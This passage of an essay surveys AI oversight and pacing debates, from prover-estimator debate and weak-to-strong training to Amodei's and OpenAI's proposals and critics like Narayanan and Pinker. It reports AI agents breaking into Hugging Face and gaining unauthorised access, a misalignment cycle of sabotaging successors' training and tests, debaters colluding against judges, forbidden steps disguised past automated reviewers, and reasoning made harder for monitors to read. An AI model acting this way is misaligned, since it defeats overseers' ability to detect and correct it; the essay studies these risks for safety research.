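*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules to address this problem. The critic becomes an "estimator" that gives each claim a probability of being true, instead of having to pick out the false one. The defender, or "prover", then has to say which of these probabilities is unreasonable. With q claims and one hidden error, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 1 − 1/q, or 99.9% for 1,000 claims. The small doubts add up to one expected error, so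 the estimator hasn't conceded that the dam is safe. To win, the prover would have to identify which claims deserve more than 99.9%, but it built the argument so that nobody could. In the simplest case, if the prover tries the same trick one level down, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², which here is one in a million.

This is progress on one kind of cheating, but Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, point to another difficulty. Debate treats a report as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct. The evidence that an AI system is safe is more like a set of inconclusive clues, and the judge still has to decide how strongly they support the conclusion together.

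Whether debate works also depends on what the debaters want. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises earlier formal work for letting the designer choose the debaters' goals, or for treating the game only as a device for analysis and training. It instead analyses how superintelligences would behave in the game a debate creates. If the two systems cared about something else more than winning, they might do better by misleading the judge together. Copies of the same model seem especially likely to find a common interest.

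### Splitting the task into parts

Another approach, called "factored cognition", is to divide the report among many checkers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe it as a close relative of debate. A person breaks a difficult task into subtasks, each small enough to finish in a manageable time. For the dam, 100 checkers might each review five pages, and a few others might then combine their verdicts.

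A further version, iterated distillation and amplification, improves the checkers by having each trained model help train the next. The engineer first judges reports with the help of ten AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to reach the same verdicts by itself, and give her ten copies of that model for the next round. After three rounds, if nothing goes wrong, a single verdict reflects what 1,000 of the original assistants could have done.

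However, a report can be wrong even when every part is right. For example, it might state in chapter 3 that electric gates will open within an hour of a flood warning, and in chapter 8 that severe storms usually cut the power. Both statements can be correct, but the gates won't open if a storm has cut the power. Someone has to notice the connection, and the person who combines the verdicts on the chapters never sees the text. Some parts will also still require judgement. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

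They also suggest working in the other direction. An AI system could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to capture what the originals showed. A second system would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. More accurate predictions would indicate that the new studies were more faithful to the originals, and people would have much less to check.

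Google DeepMind has also worked on a method that rewards a system step by step, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), two leaders of its safety team, describe in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Ordinary training rewards a system for the final result, so the system may gain from a trick that takes several steps to set up. Under the new method, it is rewarded for each step according to how useful an overseer expects that step to be. Setting up a trick therefore earns nothing, even if the overseer would never have recognised the trick. The drawback is that the system also gets no credit for good long-term plans whose value the overseer can't see.

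The team also studied people who check facts with an AI system's help. Seeing evidence that the system had found helped them a lot. When they also saw the system's reasoning and how confident it was, they trusted it too much and became less accurate. So the engineer may do better with a list of measurements than with a fluent explanation of them.

### Training on a weak supervisor's labels

Debate and task-splitting try to make the judge stronger. Weak-to-strong training, which a team at OpenAI that included Leike introduced in 2023, accepts a weak judge and hopes that the student will do better than its teacher. In the dam example, a junior engineer marks thousands of old reports as sound or unsound and gets 70% of them right. Developers train a powerful model on those marks. If it had trained on correct answers, it would have scored 90%. Researchers measure how much of the difference it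 makes up:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A student that scores 85% has recovered (85 − 70) / (90 − 70), or three quarters of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot about engineering from its earlier training. The method works best when the junior engineer's mistakes are random, because they then contain no pattern to learn, and the simplest rule that fits most of her marks is whether the dam is sound. It works worst when she is consistently wrong. If she always passes reports with neat charts, for example, a capable student will learn that pattern. Bowkis and colleagues define the tasks that matter most as those where the teacher is wrong in this consistent way.

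For those tasks, developers would have to train a model on something easier and hope that the skill carried over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn to design a better one. Bowkis and colleagues object that the model can learn only what the existing tests measure. Developers also couldn't confirm that the skill had carried over unless they could already judge work on the harder task.

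In 2026 Anthropic asked AI agents to improve the method. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this partly as a way to learn whether models can help to align themselves. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, 2026). The agents did far better than two human researchers, but the results did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

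### Handing over the research

The most ambitious method is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that people need to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They would then not have to align a superintelligence directly, which may be extremely difficult. Leike argues that they should be able to tell whether they have succeeded, because the model will be working at their own level in their own field. If people could in principle solve the rest of the problem, the model could too.

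Leike thinks such a researcher is close. During 2025, Anthropic's Claude models came to write nearly all the research code and read most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll late that year, managers of alignment research said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike also found the models easier to correct than he had feared. Early in 2025 he was worried enough about deceptive behaviour in new models to write an internal memo, but a few simple changes to training then nearly eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour in tests.

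He admits that all this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His colleagues spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge, made little progress, and aren't sure why. If models turn out to lack research judgement, he suggests having them try many ideas, then repeat the experiments with the most interesting results many times.

A reader who commented on the essay doubted that this would be enough. The reader argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Repeating an experiment will expose a fluke but not a mistake that every copy makes. People also can't just check the fuzzy parts, because the work involves small judgements throughout, such as which results to plot and which oddities to mention.

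The newest version of this approach targets problems that researchers can already measure well. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports improvements but also describes how a forbidden step in a proposed method, such as using data from the test, can be disguised to get past an automated reviewer.

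### How strong is a chain of ten steps?

Suppose it takes ten generations to get from a model people can check to a superintelligence, and each step has a 95% chance of keeping the next model aligned. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%.

| Chance that each step holds | All 10 steps hold | All 20 steps hold |
|---|---|---|
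| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

Nobody has measured the probability that control holds at a single step, and it may fall as the systems become harder to understand. Taking smaller steps helps only if the added safety of each step more than offsets the larger number of steps. Twenty half-sized steps would each need about a 97.5% chance of holding to match ten steps at 95%.

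A failure that researchers notice is much less serious than one they miss, because they can stop if they know they can't align the next model. If they caught four out of five failures and tried again each time, a 5% risk per step would fall to about 1%, and the chance of getting through ten steps unharmed would rise from 60% to 90%. Better tests could therefore help the plan as much as better training.

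It also matters whether a failure spreads from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of turning out well regardless of the one before, the tenth would have a 5% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model always made its successors misaligned, that chance would be 40%. The higher figure looks closer to the truth, because the plan gives each model a large part in making the next.

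*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this spread a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training data, slow down alignment research or sabotage the tests that would have exposed the problem. The successor would also be misaligned, and more capable. Standard tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so people might not notice when the cycle began.

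People also look at little of what the agents do. Using Anthropic's figures, Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million. A sample that small could still reveal a common fault, but it would almost certainly miss a rare one unless the monitors, which are also AI systems, flagged it.

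Failures that occur together aren't always worse for the chain. If a single training method had a 95% chance of working for all ten generations and otherwise worked for none, all ten steps would hold 95% of the time. Shared failures cause problems when people count up the evidence for a step. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten studies that each suggest the next model is safe. If each study independently had a one-in-five chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten relied on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, they would all mislead one time in five. AI researchers with the same training would be especially likely to share such a theory and could produce hundreds of studies based on it.

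### What the companies say

The three leading American developers all rely on some version of this route, and none claims to have shown that it works. Google DeepMind has published the most detailed plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens, so they plan to use AI systems to help human overseers. They assume that capability won't jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, though it might still grow very quickly. This lets them plan for the "next several scales" of system and leave more powerful ones until later. They explicitly set aside the new risks that a superintelligence would bring. In case training fails to align a model, they also plan to monitor it and limit its access, as they would with an untrusted insider.

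Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to favour ideas that might work for a superintelligence, but by July 2026 it was putting more effort into aligning current models, partly because near-future versions may drive AI research themselves. Most of the team's work on overseeing stronger systems consisted of experiments with debate, which it had not yet published.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has combined the plan with a call for caution. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wants the company to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and assemble safety cases for increasingly capable systems. OpenAI hopes to have that researcher by March 2028 (Fortune, 2026). Its staff already depend heavily on agents, and the company reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI computing a day.

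Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, people will have to trust those systems before they have a theory for judging whether to trust them. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning, a method he says is becoming less dependable. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap in the theory, because OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other values they had learned. Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

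Anthropic is similarly unsure how alignment would turn out if models built their own successors, and *When AI builds itself* lists this among the things the company is least certain about. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Anthropic also says that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which of these is happening.

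The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It recommends work on debate and on giving weaker overseers more computing power, but warns that such methods "might not scale to superhuman systems". The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

The document also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. An unaided person would not meet that requirement for controlling a superintelligence. Supporters of the step-by-step view can reply that the controller would be a person together with every trusted system built so far. That combination might be complex enough, but only if those systems deserved the trust. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for researchers to measure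 how reliable such nested oversight would be. Their measurements could begin to replace assumed figures like 95% and 99%.

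## The view that AI should be built no faster than it can be understood

The step-by-step plan leaves open how long people should wait before each step. People who take the third position would wait until developers understand the system they already have and could deal with it if it misbehaved. They can take this view without deciding whether a superintelligence can be controlled. If it can, waiting gives people time to learn how. If it can't, they are more likely to find that out while their systems are still weak enough to switch off.

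### The rule and the argument for it

In its simplest form, the rule is that developers should put a system to use only once they can understand and handle it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A very capable system that its developers don't understand could do great harm, and some of that harm might be permanent.
2. Good behaviour by one system is weak evidence about a more capable one, so developers have to check each new system separately.
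3. Checking takes time, and a company can't shorten it just because a rival is about to release something.
4. The harm that checking could prevent is worse than the cost of waiting.

Developers should therefore finish checking a system before they use it. If new systems arrive faster than people can check them, developers must either leave the newest ones idle or build more slowly, and few companies would pay to train a model they had to leave idle.

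Premise 2 would be false if developers had a good theory of their systems. An engineer can calculate the stresses in a long bridge from principles that shorter bridges have confirmed. AI developers can't do this because, as Pachocki puts it, AI is "grown more than designed". He describes OpenAI's largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and says the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He concludes that confidence in safety has to limit how far companies scale up their systems, which is close to the rule.

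Most opponents reject premise 4 because they think waiting does more harm than good. Pachocki thinks this objection has some merit. The best argument he knows for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems.

The rule also needs a standard of proof. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy (2023) argues that companies should prove a system is safe before they deploy it. He rejects partial safety, so the proof would have to be certain. Nobody could offer that for a large AI model, or for an aircraft, so his standard turns the rule into a permanent ban. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should adopt rough safety standards now and keep revising them, much as they release an early version of a product, because the science of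 AI risk could easily take decades to mature. This makes the rule workable, but it also allows companies to lower their own standards.

### What "understand and handle" could require

Understanding a system could mean being able to predict what it will do, and perhaps to explain why. Handling it could mean being able to correct it and shut it down. Developers could set a loose or strict standard for any of these abilities.

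Developers can't foresee every output, but they can try to predict how often a model will do something forbidden, such as trying to leave its test environment. If it never does so in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean trials. Even at that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day could see 100 escape attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, and a scheming model would not.

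Inspection might catch what testing misses, but Pachocki gives several reasons a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which gives models a reason to make them look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that a change in training methods or data could also make a model harder to read. It proposes several kinds of test, and a score, for how well a monitor can follow a model's decisions. A regulator could in principle require a minimum score.

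Correcting a system means finding a fault, retraining the model and confirming that the fault is gone. The last step is hard because the model may only have learned to hide the fault. Shutting a system down means stopping every copy. A company can do this on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can then run a copy. A strict shutdown test would therefore prevent companies from publishing the weights of any model dangerous enough to need the test.

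A safety case would combine all this evidence into an argument that outsiders could challenge. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a disaster, that its safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Capability tests can show that a model is too weak, but that argument stops working as models improve. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Once a model is capable enough to cause a disaster, its developer has to depend on safeguards. If the model can defeat those too, the developer has to show that it wouldn't try, and nobody yet has a reliable way to demonstrate a model's intentions.

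### Why the rule has to cover use inside the company

In June 2026 the US had no general system for approving AI models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed one based on aircraft regulation, in which outside experts would test each powerful model and the government could block or reverse its release. But unlike an unsold aircraft, an unreleased model may already be in use, writing its developer's code, running experiments and helping to train its successor. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* says the biggest question in the debate over pacing is whether to curb this use of AI.

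METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. Outsiders can't easily assess this figure because, as Diario TI notes, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time inside a company. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. A rule about public releases would not have applied at any point.

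If the law covered only releases, a company could also withhold a model from customers, take credit for caution, and use thousands of copies of the model to develop the next one. By November, Amodei wanted the checks to begin earlier, whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose each generation of models takes six months to check, a new generation arrives every three months, and a single team checks them in order.

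| Generation | Arrives | Check ends | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| 3 | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| 4 | Month 9 | Month 24 | 15 months |

After a year, the team has checked two of the four generations of models. After two years, it has checked four of eight. Each new model goes unchecked for longer than the one before, although it is probably more dangerous.

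A second team would clear the backlog, because each model would be checked as soon as it arrived. But the check on generation 1 would still end in month 6, when generation 2 was three months old and generation 3 was just arriving. If generation 1 had a hidden fault and had helped to build the others, the fault would have had two chances to spread before anyone discovered it. To keep to the rule, the company would have to release models to its own staff every six months or find a way to check each one in three months.

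AI tools could speed up the checking, but they could speed up development too. If both went twice as fast, eight generations would arrive each year and the team would check four, so it would fall behind by four a year instead of two.

### Stopping first, or building the brakes

Supporters of the rule disagree about whether developers should stop by default and have to earn permission to continue, or be allowed to continue until somebody finds a reason to stop.

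The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, belongs with the stricter group. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. Scientific agreement looks distant while safety researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely. The demand for public support reflects a separate concern, that people should have a say in whether anyone builds something that could replace them, even if it works perfectly. The statement is very short and leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met, and how to tell a forbidden project from the ordinary improvement of weaker systems.

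Carlsmith (2026) makes the case for restraint in more detail in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that developers must be able to make each new system safe, judge how risky the next step is, and hold back when it is too risky. Making a system safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the work. Without enough time, some generation will be unsafe and might kill or disempower everyone. An opponent can deny that this could realistically happen, but Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that it could, and still rejects restraint, is in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

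That is a fair reply to someone who rejects restraint in principle. It has less force against people who expect restraint to fail in practice or to create a different danger, and Carlsmith takes both worries seriously. He makes a better case for "building the brakes", meaning giving people the option to slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of ever needing brakes could still want them. But the brakes would carry a risk even if people never used them, because an international body that could halt AI development would hold enormous power, and Carlsmith counts the concentration of power among his main concerns.

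Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Halting is easier to organise because approving the next step requires evaluators to examine unreleased systems, and an international scheme might require countries to share secret methods with their rivals. Anyone who wants AI to advance as fast as people can understand it needs both, since red-lighting alone is a ban. Carlsmith adds that if some AI progress continues despite a halt, people may not have long to work out how approvals should operate.

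### Amodei's pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) favors continuing AI development by default. He says he had come to support a slowdown by September because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

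He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where such agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and those agreements might eventually include a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement, as The Indian Express reports.

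Without the evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping its promises. Amodei said they would have desks, access badges and laptops at Anthropic, and could check whether staff followed the practices the company described. Anthropic committed to this immediately and OpenAI soon followed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

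In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, and Diario TI both itemise them:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
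3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, along with the safety measures required at each, and blocks models that are too capable for the measures in place. Amodei suggests CAISSI, an AI safety body within the US standards agency NIST.

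States could pass stricter laws, and people harmed by a company's carelessness could still sue it even if it had complied.

The waiting period would limit how many times a year AI could improve itself. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can work on the next, no more than about four generations a year can build on one another, however fast they work. A 60-day wait allows about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself allows 26. In Good's intelligence explosion, the gaps between improvements shrink towards nothing, and any fixed wait prevents that. But the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and four large ones could still take AI far beyond what people understand. The wait is also not tied to how long checking takes, so if a check takes six months, a 90-day wait ends halfway through it.

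The fifth principle would make the deployment rule law, but Amodei doesn't propose any values for the thresholds. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says the plan would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before, with official approval.

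This is a serious problem for any scheme with green-lighting. Supporters can reply that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the rule is to wait. Whether that would happen depends on who has the burden of proof. The testing principle seems to require the government to find an unacceptable risk before it can act, so poor tests would favour the company. Poor tests would hold the company back under the threshold principle, because it has to show that its safety measures are good enough. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for the stronger version. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

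Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not offered a safety case for his own strategy. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't explain why he believes it is possible now or how the company would discover that it was wrong.

### A limit relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman's reason is that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond control. Like Aguirre, he and Brockman think this could be true even of a perfectly aligned system. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more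 capable. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the models.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using other tests together with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability pᵢ at each of N places in a text, then:

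perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports Pachocki's own reservations that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable in practice.

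OpenAI would rely on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Giving society time to adapt

Even if a company understands its model, schools, courts, employers and legislators also have to adapt to it. OpenAI's long-standing answer is iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger systems so that people get used to each before the next arrives. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse. Users also find faults that a company's own testers miss, and those faults do less harm in a weaker system.

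OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades, and daily life went on. This could mean society absorbs gradual change well. But OpenAI also observes that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, so people may have stayed calm because they hadn't noticed what newer systems could do.

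Gradual release helps only if institutions can respond between one release and the next. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. If a new generation arrives every three months, a law that takes three years to pass will be twelve generations out of date when it takes effect.

The alternative is to hold a system back until it is ready, as regulators do with drugs. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the US or Europe. This protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones, and he wants regulators to move faster with drugs that AI helps to discover. Holding back AI itself would also have the drawback that the public would see nothing for years and then have to adapt to everything at once.

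When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the company planned to protect itself from commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people need to see very powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine. He also couldn't think of another field in which engineers had made something safe mostly by thinking about it, and gave the example of aircraft, which became safer because people studied the crashes.

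A company can combine the two approaches by releasing a model to a few users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The company can then learn from those users' experience while it can still withdraw the model.

### Steam engines and aspirin

Critics of the rule can point out that people have often used technologies before anyone could explain them, and that waiting for the theory would have meant going without them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

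A rule that AI can't be built until there is a complete theory of it is open to a good objection, which is that the same rule would have blocked steam engines, aspirin and anaesthetics. But people can often handle things they don't fully understand. Early engineers could fit a boiler with a safety valve and test it at a higher pressure than it would meet in use. Scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work, but anaesthetists monitor each patient, adjust the dose and bring the patient round afterwards. A rule that required only enough understanding for safe handling would have allowed all three.

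Learning from experience was sometimes slow and deadly. Exploding boilers killed many people before inspections became routine, and aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years when doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. People could learn from these failures because society survived them. One exploding boiler didn't damage all the others, and boilers couldn't try to bypass their safety valves. Where an AI system's failures are similarly limited, the critics are right that experience can replace much of the need for theory. They can't assume this about a system whose first serious failure might spread everywhere or be permanent.

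### Studying something that doesn't exist yet

Another objection is that nobody can understand a system before building it. Amodei cites a general form of this problem called the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Safety research has often depended on progress in AI. For example, researchers couldn't monitor models' written reasoning until there were models that reasoned in writing. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists, as one argument against slowing down, that researchers probably do their best safety work just before someone builds the dangerous system, which would be a reason to get close to that point quickly.

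The objection would defeat a rule against building anything that people don't already understand, but the deployment rule lets developers build a model, seal it off and study it before giving it real work. It also doesn't require anyone to understand a superintelligence now. Developers only have to understand the latest generation of models before they use it to help build the next.

However, researchers have to run a model to study it, and the seal can fail, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in. A much stronger model might be dangerous during its own training. Developers would have to check such a model before training it, by forecasting its behaviour from weaker models. They could make those forecasts more reliable by making each new model only slightly more capable than one they had already checked. How small these steps would need to be depends on how suddenly new abilities appear,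 and Pachocki's account of surprising training runs suggests that developers can't yet predict that.

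## The view that development should not be slowed

Slowing AI development makes sense only if the danger justifies the delay and the rules don't create a worse danger. Opponents of a slowdown deny that one or both of these conditions hold. Some say the warnings misdescribe AI, and others fear the power that a slowdown would give to a few companies or to the state. Politicians mostly cite the race with China and the benefits of AI. People who accept one of these arguments often reject the others, and several want more regulation than the United States has now.

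### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that the warnings misdescribe AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it and left people in charge. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. A machine therefore doesn't become powerful just by being cleverer. Somebody has to give it access to money, equipment or authority, and in the meantime people can use AI to increase their own power.

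Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow even without new rules. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around electric power. In medicine, the risk of mistakes is another reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

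Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over restraint. They want to prepare society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put the defences in email filters and web browsers. They would rely on audits, narrow permissions and fail-safes inside companies.

The events of summer 2026 count against the argument about adoption. OpenAI's agents didn't need hospitals or factories to adopt them before they could break into Hugging Face, and they gained access that nobody had given them. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own systems, and this kind of use feeds recursive self-improvement. The case for resilience is stronger, though resilience only helps with failures from which a society can recover. The break-in was a failure of computer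 security, and tighter isolation and narrower permissions are the sort of remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimates a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses people's bodies as raw material.

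Pinker first argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it has to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, had made a similar argument at greater length. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects intelligence to have a limit, because he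 believes no other physical quantity is infinite, and asks why that limit couldn't be the human level.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answered Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Any limit on intelligence could be far above human level, just as the speed of light is far above any runner's speed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also doesn't need a single scale, since it compares a system with the best humans in each field.

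Alexander's open letter replying to Pinker relied more on the record of past predictions. In 2022 the two had argued about language models that couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could solve the problem. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

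Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. If the rest of the variation is unrelated from one test to another, scores on two such tests have a correlation of about 0.8. A model that does well at software engineering will therefore probably do well at grammar too. He compares Pinker's argument to *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. Although a cruise ship is bigger than a person, the parody argues that no machine can be, because size has several dimensions and some people are tall while others are fat.

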